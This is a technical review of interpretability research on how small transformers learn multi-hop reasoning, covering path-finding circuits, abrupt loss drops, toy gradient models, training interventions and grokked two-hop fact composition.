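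The network had six layers with one head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with shuffled edge lists, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

The six-layer transformer studied by Brinkmann and colleagues finds a path through a tree by working backwards from the goal, which makes sense because a node may have two children but only one parent. The first layer copies each edge's parent node to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. From the second layer on, what the paper calls a deduction head finds the edge that ends in the current node and copies that edge's parent. It completes "A B … B" with A, whereas an induction head completes "A B … A" with B. The six layers can climb five edges this way, which matches the k+1 layers that sequential querying needs for k steps.

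Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter variant of activation patching. It replaces a vector with one from another input that should carry the same information if the account is correct, so the answer should stay the same. According to the account, the head in layer $\ell$ delivers the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers, but after scrubbing the last two, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence.

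For those longer paths, the network needs to climb from other nodes in the tree as well as from the goal. The last position climbs from the goal while other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, climb from the other nodes. Register tokens are positions such as commas, or tokens whose content the network has already copied elsewhere. If the last position has climbed from the goal to some node B, and a register token holds the stretch above B, the network can add that whole stretch to the path in one lookup. Like doubling, this joins two partial chains computed in parallel.

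Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify these stretches from the register vectors after layer four, and it reached an F1 score of 93%. A probe shows only that the information is present, so they also tested whether the model uses it by replacing the register vectors with vectors from other trees. This did not change the predictions when the goal was up to four edges away and changed them very little at five. Beyond five edges, it changed them significantly, though not completely.

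Part of what remained comes from a cruder method in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. Each edge raises the score of the node it starts from and lowers the score of the node it ends in, so the two effects roughly cancel for nodes in the middle of the tree. The random guessing mechanism relies on the same kind of cancellation, with the signs reversed. The cruder method is often right on long paths, because a tree with only 16 nodes has room for few forks along them.

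In principle, six layers of doubling would cover sixteen steps, more than any path in these trees requires. But doubling is not an easy solution here, because the edge list is shuffled. An edge often comes later in the prompt than the edge below it in the tree, so the causal mask hides it from the lower edge. This is less of a problem for registers late in the prompt. In one example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the registers are at positions 39 and 44, near the end of the edge list.

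The evidence for these findings is narrower than the accuracy figure might suggest. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists. The network also had separate tokens for a node as the start of an edge and as the end of one, whereas models of ordinary text have to work out that distinction themselves.

A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that training can teach a one-layer transformer the same kind of path-finding if it writes out its steps. It first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it. One head picks the next node, while another tracks whether the network is still climbing or already on the way down. Writing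 the steps makes the output longer. For the k-hop task, Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer has to write at least k intermediate tokens unless it is very wide.

### A solution that exists may still be hard to learn

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) showed that a solution can exist but be very hard for training to find. Their task combines facts from the prompt with stored facts. For example, the prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model has to answer what day John plays. The prompt doesn't link quarterback to football, so that fact has to come from the model's weights.

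In the formal version, every link is a permutation of $N$ items, that is, a one-to-one reassignment. The prompt supplies $k$ permutations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, which change from one example to the next. Another $k$ permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ stay fixed and never appear in the prompt. The network must compute

$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

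A transformer can express this function in $\log_2 k + 1$ layers by repeatedly doubling the number of links it has followed. That is one layer fewer than for the k-hop task, because each input vector already contains both ends of a link.

The hidden permutations are hard to learn from such examples. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical query learners, which access the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent resembles such a learner because a gradient is an average over examples. Any statistical query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that is exponential in $k$, which in practice means $N^{\Omega(k)}$ computing steps or examples. With unlimited computing power, about $kN\log N$ examples would be enough. For $N = 5$ and $k = 16$, ignoring all constants, the first figure is about 150 billion steps or examples and the second is about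 130 examples.

The hidden permutations are hard to learn because partial progress doesn't make the final answers more accurate. If a network has every permutation right except one, and that one is random, its answers are no better than chance. The loss therefore provides almost no signal for gradient descent about which permutations are already correct.

Training on easier examples as well removes this obstacle. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in $N$ and $k$ if it first sees chains of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on up to $k$. At each stage, one more layer learns to join two segments of the chain that the layer below has just learned to compute. The network can also train on all these lengths at once. The layers still learn in order, because each receives no useful gradient until the layer below stops spreading its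 attention evenly.

The proofs rely on a simplified network without MLPs or a causal mask, and Wang and colleagues fixed its value matrices in advance to suit the solution. They also used the usual optimiser to train a more standard encoder, with MLPs, to follow chains of length 4. It learned the task from a mixture of 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but not from examples of length 4 alone.

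Two other experiments also included easy examples. Sanford and colleagues mixed all numbers of hops from 0 to 16 and, according to Wang and colleagues, found training difficult without shorter chains. Brinkmann and colleagues' network had to predict every node on a path, including the last ones, where the goal is only an edge or two away. Guo and colleagues' network had no one-hop questions. Its chains had only two hops and all its facts were in the prompt, so the exponential bound doesn't apply. Even so, its loss fell only slowly for several hundred steps before the abrupt drop.

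## Why the ability appears suddenly

Sequential querying has three parts: copying each parent to its child, fetching the bridge and fetching the end entity. Each part is nearly useless without the other two, and this alone could explain the jump in Guo and colleagues' network. Gradient descent strengthens a part only as much as a small improvement in it would lower the loss, so at first it makes almost no progress on any of them. Once one part works a little, improving the others lowers the loss more, and all three can grow quickly. Guo and colleagues put this idea into a three-parameter model small enough to work through by hand.

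### A model with three parameters

The model keeps only the attention scores that sequential querying needs and sets all others to zero. The parameter $\alpha$ is a child's score for its parent in the first layer. $\beta$ sets how strongly the query responds to a match in the second layer, where it fetches the bridge, and $\gamma$ does the same in the third layer, where it fetches the end entity. If one position scores $u$ and $M$ others score zero, the attention weight on that one position is

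$$\tilde{S}(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

Guo and colleagues call this an approximate softmax. They also treat the token embeddings as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two copies of the same token then match with a strength equal to the product of their own strengths, and different tokens don't match at all. The three attention weights are

$$w_1 = \tilde{S}(\alpha,\ N) \qquad w_2 = \tilde{S}(\beta w_1,\ 2N) \qquad w_3 = \tilde{S}(\gamma w_1 w_2,\ 2N)$$

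In the running example, $w_1$ is the strength with which B's buffer holds A and C's buffer holds B. The query, A, matches B's buffer with strength $w_1$ and puts weight $w_2$ on B's position, which gives it a copy of B with strength $w_2$. It then compares this copy with the one in C's buffer, so the product $w_1 w_2$ appears in the third score. The query ends up with a copy of C of strength $w_3$, and the loss is

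$$L = -\log \tilde{S}(\xi w_3,\ V)$$

Here $V = 30$ is the vocabulary size, and the constant $\xi = 30$ sets how much a full-strength copy of C raises C's logit.

The meaning of $N$ is less clear. Guo and colleagues define it as the context length, which is 23. But they took their approach from *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024), where $N$ is the number of token pairs and $2N$ is the number of positions. Guo's prompts contain ten premises, so $N$ would be 10 by Reddy's definition.

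### Why almost nothing happens at first

Write $p$ for the probability of the right answer and let $G = \xi(1-p)\,w_3(1-w_3)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = -G\, w_1 w_2$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -G\, \gamma\, w_1^2\, w_2(1-w_2)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = -G\, \gamma\, w_1(1-w_1)\, w_2\,[1 + \beta w_1(1-w_2)]$$

If all three parameters start at zero, the gradients of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are exactly zero because both contain the factor $\gamma$. Better copying in the first two layers can't help while the third layer doesn't use their output. Only $\gamma$ can change, and its gradient contains the factor $w_1 w_2$. With $N = 23$, $w_1$ is 1/24 and $w_2$ is 1/47, so their product is about 0.0009. $G$ is about 0.6, so at Guo and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $\gamma$ by only 0.00005.

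As soon as $\gamma$ is above zero, $\alpha$ has a gradient too. While attention is still nearly even, $\alpha$ grows roughly as $\gamma^2/2$, and $w_1$ grows exponentially with $\alpha$. Since $w_1$ appears in all three gradients, all three parameters grow faster. A larger $w_1$ allows $\beta$ to grow, which raises $w_2$ and speeds up $\gamma$ again.

A rough numerical integration of these gradients, with $N = 10$ and a start at zero, gives the following course:

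| Step | γ | α | β | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| 1,700 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.09 |
| 2,520 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| 2,740 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.70 |
| 2,760 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 2,810 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

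The loss falls by 2% in the first 2,500 steps and by almost all the rest in the next 300. No change in the data or the training procedure triggers the drop, and the same three equations apply throughout.

The delay depends heavily on prompt length. It grows roughly as $N^3$, because the initial growth of $\gamma$ is proportional to all three attention weights, each of which starts at about $1/N$ or $1/2N$. With $N = 23$, the delay is about 26,000 steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the time for a single induction head to emerge, which needs only two attention layers, grows with the square of the context length. The cubic growth here fits that result well, since the task takes one more lookup.

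### What the simulation can prove

Guo and colleagues trained their three-parameter model by gradient descent. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, and then the loss and all three parameters changed sharply together. The simulation omits random guessing and lacks the transformer's early, gradual improvement, so they attributed that improvement to random guessing. They attributed the jump to sequential querying, because the simulation includes that mechanism and still shows the jump.

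The timing is hard to reproduce from the published settings. If the parameters start at zero, neither value of $N$ puts the jump near step 1,000. Starting values above zero would shorten the delay, but Guo and colleagues don't report any. With $N = 23$, the delay would shrink from 26,000 steps to about 1,000 if the first layer copied parents perfectly from the start, but their simulation can't have started that way because they report that $\alpha$ jumped along with the other two parameters.

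A more serious problem is that leaving a mechanism out of a simulation is a weaker test than interfering with the transformer's own training. The simulation shows that sequential querying can produce a jump by itself, without an earlier guessing stage, but not that it caused the transformer's jump, because other mechanisms might behave the same way.

The double induction head mechanism, for instance, leads to almost the same formulas. C's search for B again gets a score of $\beta w_1$, A arrives in C's second buffer with strength $w_1 w_2$, and the query then finds C with a score of $\gamma w_1 w_2$. The main difference is that C's search also matches the second B, so $w_2$ can't rise much above one half unless the head also uses position. A simulation of this mechanism would also be flat at first and then jump. Guo and colleagues hoped their model would help explain why the transformer prefers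 sequential querying, but the formulas for the two mechanisms barely differ until the jump is well under way.

The simulation also fixes $\xi$ at 30 from the first step, but in the transformer the corresponding value grows during training. Guo and colleagues measured how much the third-layer value vector of an end entity raises that entity's own logit, and found 0.01 at the start, 7.14 at step 400 and 11.50 at step 2,000. Most of this increase therefore came while the network was still guessing. All three gradients contain $\xi$, so none of the parameters would grow if it were near zero. The guessing phase may therefore have prepared the jump, which the simulation cannot show.

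A direct test would change the transformer while it trains. An experimenter could stop the query from using the bridge in the third layer and see whether the jump disappears. They could also block the second-layer attention that random guessing relies on and see whether the jump comes earlier, later or not at all.

### Reddy's model of an induction head

Reddy studied a simpler task with the same two-stage course. Each input contains eight item-label pairs, followed by a target item whose label the network must predict. There are 32 possible labels, and the network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. When the labels change from one input to the next, the network first learns to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Later, its accuracy jumps to nearly 100% when an induction head forms.

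Reddy tested whether the guessing stage prepares the induction head. During that stage, the target item comes to attend to all the labels in the context, which might help it attend to the right one later. Reddy built a reduced model with one parameter each for attention to the previous token, matching the target with an earlier item, and attention to labels in general. With the last parameter fixed at zero, the jump still occurred and the measures of the induction head followed the same course, so general attention to labels is not a precondition for the jump in the reduced model.

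This test also leaves out parts of the network, but it is closer to the real case than Guo and colleagues' version. Reddy trained the reduced model together with a classifier on actual sequences, using the same procedure as for the full network. The link from the attention layers to the output therefore had to develop during training, whereas in Guo and colleagues' model it is there from the start.

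Reddy attributes the jump to nested nonlinearities. The output of one softmax enters the score of the next, and the model has to learn them in sequence. In Guo and colleagues' model, $w_1$ is inside $w_2$, both are inside $w_3$, and $w_3$ is inside the final softmax that produces the loss. Each softmax output changes very little until its score approaches the logarithm of the number of competing positions (3.0 for twenty positions), then rises steeply. Stacking these functions gives a loss surface with a long, nearly level stretch that ends in what Reddy calls a cliff.

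### Intervening while the network trains

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) introduced clamping, a kind of intervention that the two-hop case still lacks. Clamping holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. The paper applied it to a two-layer attention-only transformer that had to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. Early in training, the network split its probability evenly between the two labels in the prompt, and its loss stayed at ln 2. Accuracy then rose quickly to near-perfect as induction heads formed.

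In one experiment, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. The network still learned the task whichever head they left on, but the jump came later. So the extra heads sped up learning, even though the final solution didn't need them. Ablating heads after training would not have revealed this, because removing any single head then lowered accuracy by at most about 1%.

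Using clamping, Singh and colleagues identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly, and they suggest that the jump comes from their interaction. One of the three copies the label from the prompt to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated this step as easy and concentrated on how the head finds the right token. This step corresponds to $\xi$ in Guo and colleagues' model, which makes fixing $\xi$ in advance seem even more questionable.

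In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention map itself during training. Their transformer receives sixteen numbers and has to write the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, after first copying the first number. For every output they knew which inputs the network should attend to. If $\Omega$ is the set of these correct pairs of positions and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, their progress measure is

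$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

The share of attention that goes to the right places rose gradually during training, from near 0 to near 0.8. Part of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

To test whether attention was slowing the network's learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant from a chosen training step onwards. A factor of 10 made the network converge faster, whether they applied it from the start or from step 25, 50 or 75. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

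In a second experiment, the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network were frozen and the remaining parts were trained from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared. Freezing a trained MLP or the trained embeddings alone made little difference, so in this task the slow part is learning where to attend.

This is stronger causal evidence than either reduced model provides, because Gopalani and Hu altered the training of the network they wanted to explain. But besides speeding up learning, the multiplier strengthens the correct signal in every forward pass, so part of the improvement comes directly from the intervention. The frozen attention map has less of this problem, because the network could have produced that map by itself.

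The loss dropped abruptly in Gopalani and Hu's network, which had one layer and used linear attention, a form without the softmax. An abrupt drop therefore doesn't require a chain of lookups across layers or nested softmaxes, so Reddy's explanation can't be the only one. Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention is slow to learn. The three-parameter model provides a possible explanation for the two-hop task, but nobody has yet confirmed it by intervening on a two-hop network.

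### Training that stays within a few dimensions

Both Reddy and Guo and colleagues chose their parameters by hand, so their models can't show what else might have developed in a full network. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead derived such parameters from the task. They considered tasks whose answers depend on short blocks of tokens scattered through the prompt, a class that includes induction and k-hop questions.

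The paper's central result is a proof that these tasks have an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it has started there. Each dimension of the manifold corresponds to one elementary action, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the token that an earlier head retrieved". For a two-layer network with one head per layer, the manifold has 28 dimensions, however many weights the network contains.

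The proof uses symmetry. Renaming the tokens consistently, or moving a block to another place, turns one valid prompt into another that is equally likely. If the weights treat all such prompts alike, the average gradient does too, and only a few kinds of weight matrix have this property. An update can therefore change how strongly the network performs an elementary action, but it can't add an action that isn't on the list.

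Musat and colleagues proved this under six assumptions. Three concern the data: associated tokens are interchangeable, blocks have random positions, and rare tokens receive new embeddings in every sequence. The other three concern the network: its embeddings are perpendicular, each head's query and key matrices are merged into one, and the value matrices are fixed so that each head writes to its own part of the residual stream. The result holds for the gradient averaged over all possible data, whereas real training uses small batches.

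They observed in experiments that networks starting outside the manifold move towards it, but they did not prove this. The lack of proof matters because an ordinary random start almost certainly lies outside the manifold.

In the two-layer network, only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably. Three of them together form an induction head: one attends to the previous token, one matches the query with it, and one reads out the result. With only these three, accuracy on questions that require the prompt was 75%, compared with 77% for the full network. With any two of them, it was at most 5%. Guo and colleagues' model depends on three parts in the same way, since its output relies on a product of three weights.

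The fourth direction predicts a token's usual partner from memory. It grew first, and it slowed the other three, because questions that the network can already answer from memory no longer provide a useful gradient. Musat and colleagues proved that this multiplies the induction head's gradient by about

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of questions about rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose partner in the prompt differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the induction head receives only 19% of the gradient it would otherwise get. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long prompt has the opposite effect and multiplies the gradient by about $b$.

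Random guessing probably doesn't hold back sequential querying as much. A memorised pair can answer a question completely, but guessing among five end entities gives the right one a probability of only 20%. In the three-parameter model with $N = 10$, guessing would lower the starting value of the factor $1-p$ from about 0.88 to 0.80, a reduction of about 9%, compared with 81% in the example above.

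### Do starting weights decide which circuit forms?

Musat and colleagues also studied a case in which several circuits can solve the same task. A three-layer network with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They trained several thousand such networks on one-hop questions and varied only two initial strengths, which set how well the second layer can match against what the first layer copied and how well the third can match against what the second copied.

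A small change in the starting values can switch the dominant circuit from the one in layers 2 and 3 to one of the others. The transition between the two circuits that begin in layer 1 is gradual, because they use the same first-layer head and can develop together.

The circuit in layers 1 and 2 tends to win only if its rival in layers 2 and 3 also has a large initial strength. Musat and colleagues suggest that this rival, when strong, helps by suppressing the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The circuit with the largest initial weights therefore doesn't always win, and the outcome is hard to predict even when only two starting weights vary. The researchers also kept these networks within seven dimensions of the manifold throughout training, so such sharp boundaries between outcomes may not exist in an unrestricted network.

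Differences in starting weights probably don't explain why Guo and colleagues found sequential querying while Sanford and colleagues found doubling. Guo and colleagues report consistent results across random seeds. If ordinary starting weights could lead to either mechanism, some of their seeds should have produced doubling.

The training data are a more likely explanation. Only Sanford and colleagues rewarded intermediate answers, and the chains in the two tasks run in opposite directions through the prompt.

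Musat and colleagues also trained two-hop networks, with similar results. Their prompts listed the links in reverse, and the target was sometimes the one-hop answer. They projected two trained five-layer networks onto the manifold and removed every direction the networks didn't need. In the simpler circuit, the first layer copies the previous token, the second copies the end entity to the bridge, and the third copies it from the bridge to the query. This is doubling rather than sequential querying, and the weights listed for the other circuit suggest that it joins the links in the same order. Musat and colleagues don't classify either circuit in these terms.

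Both circuits are somewhat more complicated than this description. The simpler one has four essential directions and one assisting direction, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 72% without the assisting direction. The other has three assisting directions, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 59% without them. A hand-built model with one parameter per step would leave out these contributions.

The two networks differ in premise order and in whether training rewarded one-hop answers, as well as in mechanism, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two factors. Training the same architecture on forward and reversed prompts, with and without one-hop questions and from many sets of starting weights, would separate them. The starting weights could still affect which mechanism develops when the training data are mixed and favour neither.

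### Could the jump come from the metric?

Some reported jumps in ability result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase near the end. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seem to appear as models get larger. It could also apply to abilities that appear during training.

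The choice of metric doesn't explain the jump in Guo and colleagues' network. The answer is a single token, so errors can't multiply. Their accuracy plot shows the average probability of the right token, which has no threshold. The loss is a smooth function of that probability, and it also drops sharply. They kept the learning rate fixed, so a change in the training schedule can't be the cause.

Gopalani and Hu found a case where the objection does apply. When the task was just to repeat the first input number sixteen times, accuracy stayed flat for a short period, but the loss had no noticeable plateau. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have reported a small jump that was not visible in the loss.

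Even when the loss really does drop suddenly, the learning behind it can be gradual. In the table for the three-parameter model, $\gamma$ is halfway to 4.0 at step 2,520, but the loss and the attention weights $w_2$ and $w_3$ have hardly moved. The weights lag because changes in small scores have little effect on the softmax's output. This may be why Reddy saw the induction head's attention pattern appear only at the jump, while Gopalani and Hu, whose network had no softmax, saw theirs build up beforehand. To detect a two-hop circuit before it affects the answers, researchers would probably do better to track the pre-softmax attention scores than the attention maps.

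## How small models learn to chain stored facts

When the premises are in the prompt, the bridge is a token that attention can copy. A question about stored facts doesn't contain the bridge, so the network has to produce an internal vector for it from its weights, and later layers have to use that vector to recall a second fact. Small transformers trained from scratch can learn to do this, but often only long after they have fitted their training examples. Longer chains take far more examples.

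### What changes when the facts are in the weights

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, illustrate the task with two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. The two-hop question then has three tokens:

Barack, wife, born in

The answer is 1964. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "wife" can draw on "Barack" and "wife" but not on "born in". Early layers can produce the bridge, Michelle, at that position, but only the last position has access to all the information needed for the answer. In one possible solution, attention carries the bridge vector to the last position, where later layers combine it with "born in" and retrieve 1964.

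The second recall is harder than recalling the same fact directly. In the atomic fact "Michelle, born in, 1964", Michelle is a token, so her embedding is available from the first layer. In the two-hop question, a vector for Michelle exists only after several layers have run. If only those early layers store her year of birth, the network can't retrieve it. Later layers need their own copy of the fact, and they have to respond to the vector that the early layers produce for Michelle. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) points out that nothing in a simple two-hop task explicitly requires the representation of the bridge entity, here Michelle, as the output of the first hop to match its representation as the input to the second.

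### Generalisation long after memorisation

Wang and colleagues generated random facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations, each to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. In training, 95% of these facts appeared both on their own and in two-hop questions (the in-distribution facts), while the other 5% appeared only on their own (the out-of-distribution facts). They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on all the atomic facts and a random subset of the two-hop questions that can be built from the in-distribution facts.

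When trained on 7.2 two-hop examples per in-distribution fact, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions about in-distribution facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. On questions that combined two out-of-distribution facts, the network had not generalised after two million steps.

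The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, so there was hardly any delay. The published settings imply the following numbers:

| Ratio | Two-hop examples in training | Share of all possible ones | Items to store when memorising | Items to store when chaining |
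|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | at most 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | at most 78,000 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | at most 78,000 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 518,800 | at most 78,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | at most 78,000 |

The last two columns follow Wang and colleagues' explanation for the delay. A network that memorises has to store every atomic fact and every two-hop answer. A network that chains facts stores each atomic fact once in its lower layers, and again in its upper layers if the fact serves as a second hop. Memorising is quicker to learn, but chaining takes less storage, so weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, favours chaining. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as this explanation predicts.

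Wang and colleagues also varied the number of entities at a fixed ratio of 9.0. The gap between training and test accuracy, counted in passes through the data, hardly changed, so they concluded that the distribution of the data matters and its size doesn't. But since every entity has 20 relations, fixing the ratio also fixes the share of possible questions that the network sees, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of that share.

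Some evidence suggests that this share matters in its own right. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a network on whole two-hop questions, without atomic facts. The only evidence that two opening pairs, such as "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother", lead to the same bridge was that they gave the same answers when followed by the same relation. They counted how many such matches in the training data supported each test question, and accuracy rose much earlier on questions with many matches than on questions with few. In the setup with 2,000 entities, two opening pairs with the same bridge share about 2.7 continuations at a ratio of 7.2 and about 17 at a ratio of 18. A higher ratio may therefore shorten the delay by providing better evidence for the bridge as well as by making memorisation more demanding,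 although the atomic facts in that setup also reveal the bridge directly.

### The circuit and the causal tests

To see what changed during the delay, Wang and colleagues examined 300 training questions at successive checkpoints. In the finished network, the vector at "wife" carries the bridge after layer 5, while the vector at "born in" still carries the relation. The remaining layers combine the two to produce the answer.

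They tested this account with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the same question with one token replaced, for instance "wife" by another relation, inserted a vector from that run into the original run, and counted how often the answer changed. When the network had just fitted its training data, inserting the layer-5 vector from the first relation's position had very little effect. The effect grew substantially and smoothly during the delay.

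The logit lens recovered the bridge at that position throughout, so the network was already performing the first lookup when the delay began. The second lookup formed in the upper layers during the delay. The network answered these training questions correctly from the start, so it had probably memorised them as whole three-token sequences and then gradually switched to chaining.

Causal tracing shows only that the answer changed, so the foreign vector might just have disrupted the computation. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same data and network with a stricter test, cross-query semantic patching. For example, the vector at "manager" in "Anna, manager, works in" is replaced with the one at "wife" in "Barack, wife, born in". To pass, the network has to answer with Michelle's place of work.

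These patches succeeded mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues had also found the bridge. They almost never succeeded before the network generalised. This is strong evidence that the vector carries the bridge in a form that later layers can combine with a different relation.

### Two facts side by side

A task can require two stored facts without requiring the model to chain them. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare attributes, for example to predict whether one entity is younger than, older than or the same age as another. The data had 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, each with 20 possible values.

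Again, the network generalised only long after fitting its training data, but it then also succeeded with out-of-distribution facts, which training had never used in a comparison. The circuit suggests that this is because comparison needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers. Neither lookup needs the result of the other, so the lower layers retrieve both values at the same time and the upper layers compare them. In the two-hop circuit, the second lookup fails for out-of-distribution facts because it takes place in the upper layers, which have no copy of them. One way to repair this failure is to change how training presents the atomic facts, as Venuto and Venuto (2026) did with the same kind of data in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*.

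### Three stages, with or without atomic facts

Ye and colleagues tested each position in the chain separately and found three stages of learning. The network first memorised its training data, then generalised to new combinations of two in-distribution facts. In the third stage, which came later and more slowly, it began to answer questions whose first fact was out-of-distribution and whose second was in-distribution. It never succeeded when the second fact was out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues couldn't have seen the third stage because their out-of-distribution questions used out-of-distribution facts for both hops.

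Ye and colleagues found that a network can learn to combine facts without being trained on each fact separately. They trained it only on two-hop questions, with all the atomic facts removed, and it still generalised to new in-distribution combinations. It did so much earlier when training included the in-distribution atomic facts.

Atomic facts can help because the causal mask makes the vector at "wife" the same in "Barack, wife" and in "Barack, wife, born in". Training the network to answer "Michelle" to the shorter question therefore shapes the vector that the longer question needs. When Ye and colleagues withheld only some of the atomic facts, the network recovered them from the two-hop questions and from other facts about the same bridge. In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' attribute values but trained the network on comparisons that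 involved those entities, and it inferred most of the missing values.

### A bridge that the logit lens can't read

Ye and colleagues measured how often the logit lens could read the bridge from the layer-5 vector at the first relation's position:

| Origin of the bridge | After memorisation | After generalising in-distribution | After generalising to out-of-distribution first hops |
|---|---|---|---|
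| In-distribution fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Out-of-distribution fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

In the first stage, the lens could already decode 92.1% of the in-distribution bridge entities, but the later layers couldn't yet use them. Patching almost never worked, and the network could answer hardly any new questions.

A network can also get better at two-hop questions while becoming less able to name the bridge. In another run, Ye and colleagues kept the out-of-distribution atomic facts but removed the in-distribution ones. Early on, the network correctly answered some single-fact questions about the removed facts, so its output at the first relation still named the bridge. This ability then declined while two-hop accuracy kept rising. The network must still have distinguished one bridge from another, but no longer in a form that its output layer could turn into the bridge's name.

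A little algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose the later layers read the bridge vector $h$ only through a matrix $W$. If training rotates the vector by some matrix $R$ and adjusts $W$ to match, the later layers receive exactly the same information:

$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

The logit lens uses the output matrix $U$ instead. It calculates $URh$, which generally favours a different token than $Uh$ does, so the lens fails even though the network's two-hop answers stay the same. Atomic facts remove much of this freedom because they require the network to output the bridge's name at that position.

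In some tasks, the bridge may not have a single vector form. Chang and colleagues found that when the same input affects the answer along several paths, such as directly and through the bridge, the network represents the bridge differently depending on context. They suggest this is one reason the logit lens can fail to detect it.

### Clusters of bridge vectors

Many questions lead to the same bridge, so one can check whether the network represents it consistently without translating it into a token. For a bridge $b$, let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the layer-5 vectors from different in-distribution first hops that lead to it, and $c_b$ their average. Ye and colleagues define the cohesion of the bridge as

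$$\mathrm{cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, c_b)$$

A value of 1 means all the vectors point in the same direction. Cohesion rose as the network generalised to new in-distribution combinations. The vectors from out-of-distribution first hops moved towards the same average later, as the network began to answer questions starting from those facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that success on both kinds of question goes together with closer alignment of a bridge's vectors.

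One flaw of cohesion as a measure is that it would also be high if the vectors for all bridges pointed in roughly the same direction. Chang and colleagues avoid this by taking the average similarity between vectors with the same bridge and subtracting the average similarity between vectors with different bridges. They too found clusters, which were tighter where the training data contained more evidence that two openings were equivalent.

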